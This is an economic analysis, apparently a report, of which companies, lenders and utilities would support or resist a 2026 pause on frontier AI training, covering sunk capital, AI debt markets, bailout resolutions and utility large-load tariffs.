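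The hyperscalers' public statements reflect this mixture of interests. Amazon didn't support an industry-wide slowdown, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, and an Amazon spokesperson said the company does not see "a choice between progress and safety". Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward". The Los Angeles Times reports that Microsoft executives also called for some sort of pause, and that the company published a code of conduct promising that its models will never resist correction or shutdown.

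Amazon plans more capital expenditure in 2026 than any other company, so its caution fits the sunk-capital argument. But Alphabet plans to spend nearly as much, and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, took the opposite view. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, lead teams that develop models, and they may not speak for the parts of their companies that build and rent out data centers. The companies' lobbying requests when a bill is close to passing would be better evidence.

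### Why did AI labs call for a slowdown?

AI labs have signed some of the largest computing contracts in history, and McCluskey's model predicts that they would lose a greater share of their value in a pause than any other group. Yet Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right."

Amodei's proposals in that essay would not have reduced anyone's use of chips. Independent monitors inside a lab can watch a training run without stopping it. Shared safety standards, and checks that Chinese companies follow them, could lead to limits on computing later but would not impose any by themselves. The waiting period he proposed afterwards would not idle the machines either. A lab could therefore support all of these proposals and still use all the data-center capacity it had rented.

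The training delays at Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence of real alarm than essays are, because delaying a model gives competitors time. The delays are still small compared with a two-year pause, and a lab may also delay a model for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

The timing also suggests that the warnings weren't purely a sales tactic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and a company in that position doesn't usually want investors to hear that its industry may lose control of its products. But warnings about dangerous models also advertise how powerful the models are, and looking responsible may have helped Anthropic with regulators. Altman had a simpler choice because he postponed OpenAI's share sale.

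#### Protection from competitors

Luria offers a less flattering explanation. He told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI have grown large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like, and "if they can do that, they can prevent competition." Economists have long suspected established companies of supporting regulation for this reason. If, hypothetically, a team of monitors cost a lab $20 million a year, the expense would be trivial for Anthropic, whose second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion, but substantial for a start-up with sales of $50 million.

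Whether regulation protects the leaders depends on its form. If the government issued only a few licenses for frontier development, newcomers would stay out and the leaders would keep their customers. A cap on model capabilities would erode their lead, because they would have to stop at the cap while everyone else caught up, as in Ives's argument about rivals closing the gap. So if the protection explanation is right, leading labs will favor licenses, audits and reporting rules, and will resist a cap. Their behavior so far roughly fits this, but a lab that sincerely worried about safety and thought a cap would hand the lead to China would behave the same way.

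The explanation fits the labs chasing the leaders less well. If pacing were a scheme by Anthropic and OpenAI to shut out competitors, Musk and Hassabis, who run competing labs, should have objected. They supported it instead, though they may have thought their labs were large enough to benefit too.

Huang has his own version of the argument. Hong quotes him telling people to "read between the lines" of the labs' requests, because he thinks the labs "want to be relieved of the laws we do have". On this view, labs would accept new rules in return for protection from lawsuits over harm their products cause. None of Amodei's three proposals would change who is liable for damage, but a lab could argue in court that it had taken reasonable care by meeting the agreed safety standard. Huang offered no evidence that the labs have this motive, and Nvidia gains if the public distrusts the people calling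 for a slowdown.

#### Relief from a spending race

MacCarthy and Klaus think OpenAI and Anthropic are stuck in a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two labs together earn $100 billion a year from customers, before training costs. Each can spend either $40 billion or $15 billion on training. If they spend the same, they share the customers equally, and if one spends more, it wins 80% of them.

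| Training spending | Lab A's profit ($ billion) | Lab B's profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend 40 | 10 | 10 |
| A spends 40, B spends 15 | 40 | 5 |
| Both spend 15 | 35 | 35 |

Lab A earns more by spending $40 billion whatever Lab B does. If Lab B also spends $40 billion, Lab A earns $10 billion instead of $5 billion, and if Lab B doesn't, Lab A earns $40 billion instead of $35 billion. Lab B is in the same position, so both spend $40 billion and earn $10 billion each. A limit that both had to obey would raise each lab's profit by $25 billion a year. Promises alone would not be enough, because each lab would still earn more by breaking them. Monitors with access to both labs could help each lab check that the other is complying, so labs have a financial reason to want monitors as well as a safety reason.

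But labs have already signed contracts for much of their computing. If both labs in the example had take-or-pay contracts for $40 billion a year, agreeing to train less would not by itself save them money. They would gain only if they could use the spare capacity to serve customers. Relief from the race is therefore a better reason for a lab to avoid signing its next contract than to train less under its current one. MacCarthy and Klaus expect the relief to come from a shortage of new data centers, which would make training more expensive for everyone.

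If Kress is right about rental rates, labs that reserved computing early may have less to fear from a short training pause than the size of their commitments suggests. If a lab agreed to pay $2 an hour for a chip that now rents for $4, the market price would have to fall by more than half before the lab was paying more than a new customer would. During the pause, the lab could use the chips for inference, or rent them to someone else if its contract allowed that. Labs would be in much more trouble if a pause also stopped investors from funding them, because they would still have to pay for the chips.

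### Meta and xAI

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it could pay for its data centers during a pause more easily than a lab that depends on selling AI. Ives thinks Meta is one of the companies that would use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. A voluntary slowdown by those two labs would therefore suit Meta well, but a law that applied to every frontier developer would take away that opportunity. It would also leave Meta with chips bought to train stronger models, though Meta could still use many of them to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

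xAI, Musk's lab, is now part of his company SpaceX. It built its own giant data centers around Memphis, so it has more sunk capital of its own than a lab that rents, and the sunk-capital argument predicts that it would oppose a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times lists SpaceX executives among those who called for some sort of pause. This is weak evidence, because Musk has done something similar before. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and he launched xAI a few months later.

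### Which companies does sunk capital predict well?

The sunk-capital argument is right about which side Nvidia takes, and possibly about Amazon, but wrong about the other companies, at least on the mild proposals of September 2026.

| Company | Capital at stake | Position in September 2026 | Does sunk capital predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $390 billion of supply commitments by October, plus guarantees | Against a coordinated slowdown | Yes, but lost sales are a larger reason |
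| Amazon | The largest capex plan for 2026 | Did not support an industry-wide slowdown | Possibly |
| Alphabet | Nearly as large a capex plan, and its own chip business | Its AI chief was supportive | No |
| Microsoft | A $170 billion capex plan and a stake in OpenAI | Executives were supportive | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Very large contracts for computing that they rent | Called for pacing | No |
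| xAI | Its own data centers | Musk was supportive | No |

A chipmaker with no supply commitments would also want to keep selling chips, so even Nvidia's opposition is not good evidence that sunk costs are what matter. The commitments make Nvidia's position harder to change, though. A chipmaker that stood to lose only future sales could wait out a two-year pause, but Nvidia would have to pay for memory that it could not sell.

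The argument better explains what labs refuse than what they support. Amodei wants monitors and a waiting period, but he rejects a pause and has not adopted Lifland's proposed cap on computing. The labs therefore stop supporting measures at about the point where those measures would leave machines idle. Fear of China and belief in the benefits of AI could explain the same limit.

Nvidia, the cloud companies and the labs also have more and more contracts with one another. If OpenAI failed during a long pause, Oracle would lose a customer, Microsoft's stake would lose much of its value, and Nvidia could have to pay rent in Ohio. Companies that disagreed about monitors in September would then have a common reason to end the pause. Their response to Senator Sanders's bill, which goes much further than Amodei's proposals, will better show how united they are.

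## What would lenders, specialist AI clouds and shareholders do?

Technology companies borrow to build many of their data centers, so a pause could also hurt their lenders. Lenders mainly want to be repaid, and a government guarantee of their loans would protect them as well as an end to the pause would. A specialist AI cloud that borrowed to buy chips has fewer choices, because it might go bankrupt before either happened.

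### How a data center borrows money

Meta will be the tenant of Hyperion, a huge data center project in Louisiana, but it did not borrow the money for it in its own name. 李, in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the arrangement:

1. Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the project jointly. The funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%.
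2. The funds put in about $3 billion. A holding company called Beignet Investor raised another $27 billion by selling bonds.
3. Meta leases the site and pays rent.
4. The rent pays the interest on the bonds and gradually repays them.

The bonds pay 6.581% a year and mature in 2049, according to Protos' *Meta’s AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared*. Initial interest is therefore about $1.8 billion a year.

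In July 2026 Meta financed a campus in El Paso, Texas, in the same way, with BlackRock funds in place of Blue Owl. An analyst at the rating agency S&P called it almost a copy of the earlier deal. According to 赵 in *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, Meta starts paying rent in 2028, can renew the lease every four years up to four times, and owes a large penalty if it leaves early. Meta also pays any construction costs above 105% of the budget. In both deals it guarantees the site's remaining value, so bondholders should be repaid even if it doesn't renew.

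Lenders to neoclouds rely more on collateral, property they can take if the borrower stops paying. CoreWeave has put chips and customer contracts into separate companies that borrow against them. KSL's *Private credit roundup* lists loans of $2.3 billion in 2023, $7.5 billion in 2024 and $8.5 billion in March 2026. The lenders were mostly private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, and included Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and BlackRock.

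### Where a pause would break the chain

If frontier training were paused, Meta would still owe rent on Hyperion, so it would take the first loss. It could use the site for inference or advertising. If it left at a renewal date, its guarantee should cover the bonds. Without that guarantee, Blue Owl's funds would lose their $3 billion before bondholders lost anything. Bonds supplied 90% of the outside money, so in that case bondholders would lose money if the outside investors' stake fell in value by more than 10%.

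A construction moratorium could be worse for bondholders. S&P noted that Meta can cancel the El Paso lease without a penalty if a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months, and that the bondholders have no direct claim on the buildings. A long enough government ban might count as one. New York's one-year ban would be too short by itself, but the 18-month ban that New Mexico legislators have discussed would be almost long enough.

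CoreWeave is in a weaker position than Meta because it has no advertising business to fall back on. It leases data centers for 15 years or more and rents out the computing for shorter terms, as the investor newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. A training pause wouldn't cancel existing contracts, but it might discourage customers from renewing. Losses would fall first on CoreWeave's shareholders, then on holders of its unsecured bonds, and last on lenders with a claim on the chips. In a full halt, even those lenders could lose heavily, because the chips would lose value just as customers stopped paying.

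A specialist AI cloud might run out of new funding before it lost any customers. *CoreWeave-Aktie*, a German article from Investing.com, reports that CoreWeave invested $14.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and generated about $2 billion from operations. The company had a little over $4 billion in cash and about $10.6 billion of debt due within a year. Its managers expected customer deposits of about $9 billion over the following three months to cover much of the gap. If they expected a pause, customers would have good reason to delay those deposits, and lenders to refuse new loans.

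### The October sell-off

In mid-October 2026, AI debt prices fell sharply even though no government had ordered a pause. Most of the widely repeated figures come from three news organizations. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Flashes Red Again* credits Bloomberg for the price of CoreWeave's bonds, and UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%* credits CNBC for their yields. Mint and Hindustan Times drew on the Financial Times for project bonds and stock market listings. Parekh gives the figures for new debt.

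| What fell | Figure | Original report |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 | Below 80 cents on the dollar on October 14 | Bloomberg |
| CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 and 2032 | Yields of 14.9% and 14.8% on October 14 | CNBC |
| Hyperion bonds | Just under 92 cents | Financial Times |
| Bonds for Microsoft's Project Excalibur | Below 88 cents | Financial Times |
| Listings of SB Energy and Firmus, a data center developer | Delayed or shelved | Financial Times |
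| New AI debt worldwide | $113 billion in June, $23 billion in September | Unclear |

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn at the current price if the borrower repaid in full, so yields rise when prices fall. CoreWeave had sold these bonds earlier in the year at yields below 10%.

The fall in new debt looks smaller when compared with Bank of America's figures. The bank counted $270 billion of bonds sold by AI companies by early July, or about $45 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising*. September's total would then be about half the monthly average, although the two counts may cover different kinds of debt. The fall came before the October sell-off, so lenders were already more cautious. In September, CleanSpark had to offer investors large concessions to finance a data center for Meta, according to The Information's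 *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

Fear of higher interest rates seems to have triggered the sell-off. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave stock, bond set for weekly plunge* quotes analysts at BCA Research who blamed a high inflation figure and CoreWeave's heavy debts. Investors also worried about slower growth at Anthropic, OpenAI's delayed listing and Gartner's warning about write-downs. Hyperion's fall may have had little to do with AI, because government bond yields had also risen, and a bond repaid over more than 20 years loses roughly a tenth of its price when yields rise by one percentage point.

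CoreWeave's fall reflected investors' doubts about the company itself. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* reports that insuring its debt against default for five years cost 11.3% of the amount insured per year. Traders usually assume that lenders recover about 40% after a default, so insurers would lose 60%. Dividing 11.3% by 60% gives a default rate of about 19% a year, which compounds to a chance of about 61% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers charge extra for taking the risk. Analysts at Evercore thought bond investors were reading too much into the yields, and CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, called the reaction "irrational".

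The best evidence about government restrictions comes from New Mexico, where about $18 billion of loans for Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center, fell to stressed prices after delays in obtaining power permits. According to KSL, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC said investors preferred projects close to completion. Lenders to unfinished sites therefore have the most to fear from a moratorium.

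In October, lenders mainly responded by selling or asking for more interest. Investors who expected a pause could do the same long before a law passed, and whoever bought the debt from them would then have the same reason to oppose it. On November 25, after the wider market fall, CoreWeave's 2031 bonds cost about 74 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would gain about a third, plus interest, if the company repaid in full.

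### Who holds the debt, and who could organize?

Banks arrange many of these deals. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, for example, led the sale of the El Paso bonds. A bank that sells bonds to other investors earns a fee and passes on most of the risk, so it would lose more from an end to new deals than from a default. Private credit funds keep more of the loans they make. Carlyle estimated that these funds might finance about $1 trillion of AI computing, more than half of the money they now manage, and advised lenders to limit their exposure before construction speeds up further.

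PIMCO, a large bond manager, bought about $18 billion of the Hyperion bonds, roughly two-thirds of the total, and BlackRock funds bought over $3 billion. PIMCO's share is so large that free riding by other holders wouldn't stop it from defending the bonds. But it invests mostly for clients such as pension funds, insurers and savers, who bear the losses. If the bonds lost 20% of their value, those clients would lose about $3.6 billion, while PIMCO, if it charged a fee of 0.5% a year, would lose only about $18 million a year in income.

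Insurers and pension funds are large enough to hire lobbyists, and their associations already have some. But AI debt is only one of their many investments, and they have other things to lobby for. An insurer that held mostly Meta's bonds might even benefit from a training pause. In July, Alphabet's plan to spend more on AI helped push down the prices of Microsoft's and Amazon's bonds, partly because investors expected more AI borrowing. If a pause led these companies to borrow less, the bonds they had already sold could rise in price.

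Shareholders and bondholders can want different things from the same company. Hyperion's bonds hit a record low of 94.4 cents on the dollar on a day when Meta's shares rose as much as 9%. Shareholders profit if an expensive bet on AI succeeds, while bondholders never get more than they are owed. Shareholders would therefore have more reason than bondholders to fight a pause that mainly removed the chance of very large profits.

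#### Savers and neoclouds

Millions of savers own AI shares and bonds through funds they didn't choose for their AI holdings. CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* describes a fund that holds CoreWeave bonds only because they are in the index it follows. 中财网's *AI数据中心债监管意外松绑 401k投资风险悄然上升* (2026), a short unsigned report, claims that many American workplace retirement accounts hold data center debt through bond funds.

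A saver with $100,000 in a bond fund that had 1% of its money in AI debt would lose $200 if that debt lost 20% of its value, and few people would join a campaign over that amount. Savers in funds that track the whole stock market could lose much more, but they also own shares in the software companies whose stock rose when Amodei called for a slowdown. Companies with lobbyists would probably organize the campaign and cite savers' retirement accounts, an argument likely to appeal to a president who cares about the stock market.

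There are few neoclouds, and they could lose everything in a pause. Suppose a neocloud owes $8 billion on a cluster worth $10 billion, and a pause cuts the cluster's value to $7 billion. The shareholders lose their whole $2 billion, and the lenders are $1 billion short. If a lobbying campaign had a 5% chance of ending the pause and restoring the old value, it would be worth $100 million to the shareholders and $50 million to the lenders. The shareholders would favor such an unlikely campaign more strongly, especially since the money the company spent on it might otherwise go to the lenders.

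But the neocloud might not have the money. Loan agreements often let lenders limit a struggling company's spending. CoreWeave's third-quarter interest costs were $846 million, about four times its operating income. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030 even without a pause, and a larger company that bought one would have its own view of a pause.

Nvidia may speak for the neoclouds, since it has invested in several of them and sells them chips. In October Jensen Huang publicly defended CoreWeave and said it wouldn't need a financial backstop from Nvidia. *CoreWeave-Aktie* also reports that CoreWeave's shares rose 22.3% on November 23 after Nvidia brought Huang back to lead the company, a move its chairman had earlier ruled out. The shares lost the whole gain within two days. If Huang's return lasts, the neoclouds have regained their best-connected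 ally.

### What financial firms have asked for so far

Reports on the October sell-off describe lenders who wanted higher interest and stricter loan terms. They don't mention any financial firm campaigning against an AI pause or limits on data centers, but this is weak evidence that none has, since lobbying often appears only in official disclosure filings.

The closest known example concerns the rules for selling data center debt. The law firm Latham & Watkins asked the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whether certain data center bonds counted as "asset-backed securities". After the 2008 financial crisis, the law required sellers of such securities to keep part of the risk, usually 5%, and restricted them from betting against what they sold. According to Mondaq's *SEC Moves Quickly To Confirm A Familiar Exchange Act ABS Test*, the firm argued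 that a mortgage or car loan turns into cash by its own terms, while a data center keeps operating after its bonds are repaid.

On July 29, 2026, the SEC's staff agreed to a request to let sellers of some data-center bonds keep less of the risk, so more of it may end up with savers. The staff's letter covers bonds whose issuer owns the data center itself, and it has no legal force, as Stan (2026) notes in *Data centre securitisation*. The request was about data centers' borrowing costs, and a firm could want to lower those whatever it thought about limits on AI training.

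### Rescue instead of repeal

Lenders who expected losses in a pause could ask the government to cover them. They would have to convince it that the losses would hurt everyone else, but they wouldn't have to settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Economists use the term "systemic risk" for the danger that a failure in one part of the financial system will bring down others.

The case for a rescue rests partly on how closely AI companies depend on one another. Mint quotes the Bank for International Settlements as saying that "a significant portion of financing and commercial relationships in AI are self-referencing". Nvidia, for example, invests in neoclouds that buy its chips and rent them to labs that Nvidia also funds, so it could lose as both an investor and a supplier if a lab failed. Parekh also puts AI investment at 3.6% of the American economy, compared with 2.2% for the railroads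 at their peak.

A rescue might not be needed, despite the close connections. Meta and the other hyperscalers could cover large losses with income from their other businesses. Private credit funds often don't let investors withdraw money quickly, so a sudden run is less likely than at a bank. The danger is greater if banks have lent heavily to those funds, which outsiders can't easily check because many of the loans are private.

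Some politicians have tried to rule out a rescue in advance. On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' announcement, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), the resolution opposes emergency loans and government investment for insolvent AI companies, which would instead go through ordinary bankruptcy. It supports help for workers and protection for people who depend on pension and retirement funds. The resolution would also deny extra money or "exceptional regulatory support" to financial institutions in trouble because of AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, so it covers lenders too.

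The idea has supporters in both parties. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reported that Senator Schiff planned a similar resolution. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), a conservative column in Townhall, argues that Republicans should back the House version because companies that expect a rescue take worse risks. It also warns that OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the government would make it harder to let the company fail. The White House ruled out a bailout in 2025, according to Quartz.

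These promises would be hard to keep in a crisis. The House resolution is not binding, and in 2008 the government rescued banks despite widespread anger. Dean Baker, an economist who supports the resolution, said in the caucus's announcement that the financial industry was "prepared to act" in 2008 to secure a bailout that benefited it. Lenders that seem disorganized now could organize quickly if they started losing money.

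A government can also help companies without giving them cash. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call looser rules and tax relief "covert" bailouts, a term from the law professor Cheryl Block. Their examples include the SEC letter and a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November. This is too broad a use of "bailout", because easier permits would not repay a neocloud's existing loans, and more construction might lower the rent it could charge. Still, a lender that couldn't get public money might settle for a rule change, such as an exemption that let its borrower keep training models during a pause.

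Casar is behind both the no-bailout resolution and a bill to pause advanced AI, and the two could work against each other. If lenders believed that no rescue would come, they would lend less to risky projects now, and a later pause would strand less capital. But those who had already lent could not count on a rescue, so they would have more reason to fight the pause, unless the law that created it also compensated them.

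## Would electric utilities and power suppliers fight a pause?

An American electric utility typically has a monopoly over delivering power in its area, and state regulators limit its profits in return. Morningstar's *2026 Utilities Sector Overview Insights* (2026) calls this a "regulatory bargain". Under it, utilities earn more when they build more, which gives them a reason to welcome data centers. But regulators usually let them charge customers for what they have already built, so a utility that loses a data center can still recover most of the money it spent to serve it.

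### Who pays for an idle power plant?

A state regulator sets a utility's prices to cover its running costs, the gradual wear on its equipment, and a return on its rate base, which is the money the utility has invested and not yet recovered. Utilities generally pass on fuel costs without a markup, so most of their profit comes from that return. The regulator can refuse to let customers pay for spending it considers imprudent, in which case shareholders lose the money.

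Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility builds a $1 billion power plant to serve one data center. It borrows half the money at 6% and raises the rest from shareholders, who are allowed a 10% return. In the first year, the shareholders earn $50 million that they would not have earned without the plant. Paying for the plant in equal installments over 30 years costs $89 million a year, not counting fuel or staff.

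Then a pause leads the AI company to abandon the data center, and the plant never runs. If the commission thinks building the plant was prudent at the time, the other customers still have to pay for it. The table shows who bears the $1 billion cost, in today's money, if those customers are a million households.

| Arrangement | AI company ($ million) | Households ($ million) | Utility shareholders ($ million) | Extra cost per household |
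|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | $89 a year for 30 years |
| Company pays at least 85% for 12 years | 569 | 431 | 0 | $13 a year for 12 years, then $89 for 18 |
| Company pays everything still owed when it leaves | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| No contract, and the commission refuses half the cost | 0 | 500 | 500 | $44 a year for 30 years |

The 85% contract covers only 57% of the cost, because it ends 18 years before the households finish paying for the plant. None of the contracts would help much if the AI company went bankrupt and had not put up collateral.

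The shareholders lose money only if the commission refuses to let the utility charge customers for some of the plant's cost. That is most likely if the utility built the plant before it had a customer under contract. According to Heatmap, the biggest risk in a collapse of data center demand is that households will have to pay for underused plants, especially where utilities build before customers have signed contracts. A utility that had built this way would probably put more effort into persuading its commission than into ending the pause.

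### Contracts that make data centers pay

Large-load tariffs shift the loss from households to data center companies through minimum payments, deposits and exit fees. Ohio's utility commission approved one of the best-known examples in July 2025, for the local subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP). New data centers that sign up for more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of that power for up to 12 years, even if they use less, and owe a fee if they cancel. Jefferies' *Data Centers Face Growing Policy Headwinds* notes that tariffs like Ohio's are meant to discourage speculative requests, and that the queue of large customers has begun to shrink in several regions with stricter connection rules.

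Texas has asked for money earlier in the process. Most large customers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, to be included in a study of how much power the grid could supply them, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That comes to $50 million for a one-gigawatt data center. FirstEnergy, a utility that serves six other states, estimates that each gigawatt of contracted demand leads to about $250 million of spending on transmission lines. At that rate, the Texas deposit would cover only a fifth of the spending on lines and none of the cost of a power plant. It might discourage speculators, but it wouldn't protect households from the costs of a long pause.

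Since December 3, 2026, there has also been a national minimum, set by the permitting law that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer had criticized as a covert bailout. The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Senate bill, explains that utilities may not charge other customers for the extra cost of serving a data center of 20 megawatts or more. They must also get financial assurances before they build. PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law, So Now Who Pays* (2026) adds that the data-center company stays liable for the extra cost if it stops buying power early. Regulators will have to decide what the utility would have spent anyway, for example when it replaces a worn-out transformer with a larger one.

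The law doesn't protect households from every data center that might close. Its rules on household rates apply only to sites that connect after it took effect and leave in place arrangements that states had already approved, according to Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique*. Data centers that connected earlier in the AI boom therefore keep whatever terms they negotiated.

These protections could make data center companies fight a pause harder. In the example, a company that owes everything on the plant when it leaves has $1 billion more committed capital than a company with no contract. But the protections could also make it harder for the industry to argue that a pause would raise household bills.

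### How much utilities plan to build

American utilities will invest about $1.4 trillion from 2026 through 2030, according to an estimate by the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association of investor-owned utilities. Morningstar's *US Utilities Outlook* (2026), which cites the estimate, also projects that utilities' spending will rise by 17% in 2026 and 10% in 2027. Some of this money is for data centers, but some is for replacing old equipment and protecting the grid against bad weather.

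- **Duke Energy** plans to spend $103 billion from 2026 through 2030. T&D World's *Utility Business Notes* reports that it would spend another $5 billion to $10 billion if its pipeline of 15.4 gigawatts of data centers goes ahead. Some of the projects it has already signed may be in the $103 billion.
- **FirstEnergy** has contracts for 7.9 gigawatts of large customers. At $250 million per gigawatt, they would require about $2 billion of transmission, roughly a tenth of the $19 billion in its current five-year plan. Its chief financial officer said that most of the coming increase in transmission spending is for work on the existing grid.
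- **AEP** plans to spend $100 billion from 2027 through 2031, according to T&D World's *AEP Leaders Bump Capex Plan to $100B*. It expects demand on its system to more than triple by 2031, and its rate base to grow from about $85 billion to $162 billion.

AEP has the most to lose of the three. Its contracts with large customers rose 22% to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). That project accounts for about an eighth of the total, and its developer, SB Energy, is untested.

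If half of AEP's planned $77 billion increase in rate base depended on data centers, and AEP financed it like the plant in the example, cancelling that half would cost shareholders about $1.9 billion a year by the end of 2031. AEP earned $1.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so this would be a large loss, but of expected growth rather than sunk capital, because AEP hasn't spent the money yet.

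### Power companies without a guaranteed return

Independent generators have no captive customers. They sell electricity at market prices or under contracts, so nobody has to cover their losses if a plant turns out to be unnecessary. Heatmap expects that if data center investment collapsed, utilities would cancel planned gas and nuclear plants, and developers in wholesale markets would do worse. A long construction moratorium would hurt these developers similarly by removing demand they had counted on. Owners of existing plants would be hurt less, since the data centers they already supply would keep running, but power prices would probably rise more slowly.

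Companies that make gas turbines, such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, are in much the same position as Nvidia, and they can't ask a commission to make households pay for an idle factory. But they have other customers, since utilities also need turbines to replace old coal plants.

Some of the demand for turbines comes from data centers that generate their own power. Bank of America analysts project that data centers' power demand through 2030 will exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 gigawatts (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). They therefore expect data centers to rely more on gas generators and batteries at their own sites. These generators would be among the first assets to lose value in a full halt.

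### What happened when Texas stopped connecting data centers

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop connecting new data centers to the grid until they had audited the industry's power and water use. Large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The research firm BloombergNEF thought the order put 20% of the national data center pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, 2026).

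At least two large power companies supported the Texas governor's pause on data centers. *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze* (Penrod, 2026) reports that executives at Sempra, which owns 80% of the Texas utility Oncor, cited growing public opposition and the need for a lasting solution. Sempra's chief executive, Jeff Martin, told analysts that the company's long-term view of Oncor had improved. Vistra, an independent generator, also backed the pause. *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jim Burke, wanted "to see the queues culled".

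Their support makes sense if they thought most of the projects would never be built. Oncor had 298 gigawatts of requests in its queue, several times Texas's peak demand. An audit that removed speculative projects would let the utility plan for real customers, and a short pause might prevent a longer one by calming voters. Sempra also depends on state regulators to approve its prices, so it had good reason not to criticize the governor in public. Vistra's support is more surprising because it has no monopoly to protect.

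Some people who weren't building data centers also objected to the delays. KSAT's *Industry warns of blackouts, economic woes if Texas overreacts* (2026) reports that the order also held up connections for other industries. Separately, state leaders called for delaying new transmission lines in West Texas, and the grid operator warned that the region could face rolling blackouts without them. Oil and gas companies wanted the lines too. A moratorium that stopped only data center connections would give these industries less reason to join the opposition.

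Texas is the best evidence so far of how power companies would behave, but the order there was temporary and the state's leaders still wanted data centers. A company could support that order and still fight a ban that lasted for years.

### What each side wants from regulators

EEI wants more data centers to be built. In 2025, it told the federal government that its members were committed to grid investments that support the growth of AI. EEI's *America's Electric Companies Are Protecting Customers* (2026) says that 24 states have adopted agreements that make developers pay for new infrastructure. EEI also argues that data centers lower other customers' bills by sharing the cost of the grid. Entergy, for example, expects its customers in three southern states to save $7 billion.

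New data centers can in principle lower electricity prices by spreading a utility's costs over more sales, but customers may not get the savings. Suppose a utility has $1 billion of costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. New data centers raise its costs to $1.1 billion and its sales to 12.5 billion kilowatt-hours, so the price should fall to 8.8 cents. If the utility's regulator set the price using the new costs but the old sales, the price would rise to 11 cents and the utility would collect $275 million more than it needed. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) accuses some utilities of trying to get prices set this way.

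Consumer advocates are also suspicious of utilities. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that created a separate price class for data centers, and advocates have accused the state's largest utility of trying to make households pay part of the cost anyway, according to The Spokesman-Review's *With electricity bills rising, some states consider new data center laws*. Because their complaint is about who pays, some might even oppose a pause that left households with the bill for half-used power plants.

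The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, says its members are willing to pay the full cost of their power but don't want rules that apply only to them. A review the coalition released in May found no historical evidence that data centers had raised household bills under existing rates. It also linked data centers to roughly half of a recent rise in what PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available, as Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) reports.

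State regulators have also focused mostly on cost. A commission can make data centers pay more or wait longer for a connection, but governors, legislators or local governments usually decide whether to stop them altogether.

### The bills in Congress

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. The bill would have given state commissions two years to consider a rule making sites of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, but it would not itself have required data centers to pay. Google and Microsoft supported the bill, according to *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (E&E News). ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change states were already making, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

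Senate Democrats later blocked the bill. The permitting law has since gone further by banning the cost shift outright for new data centers, so there may be little reason to revive the bill.

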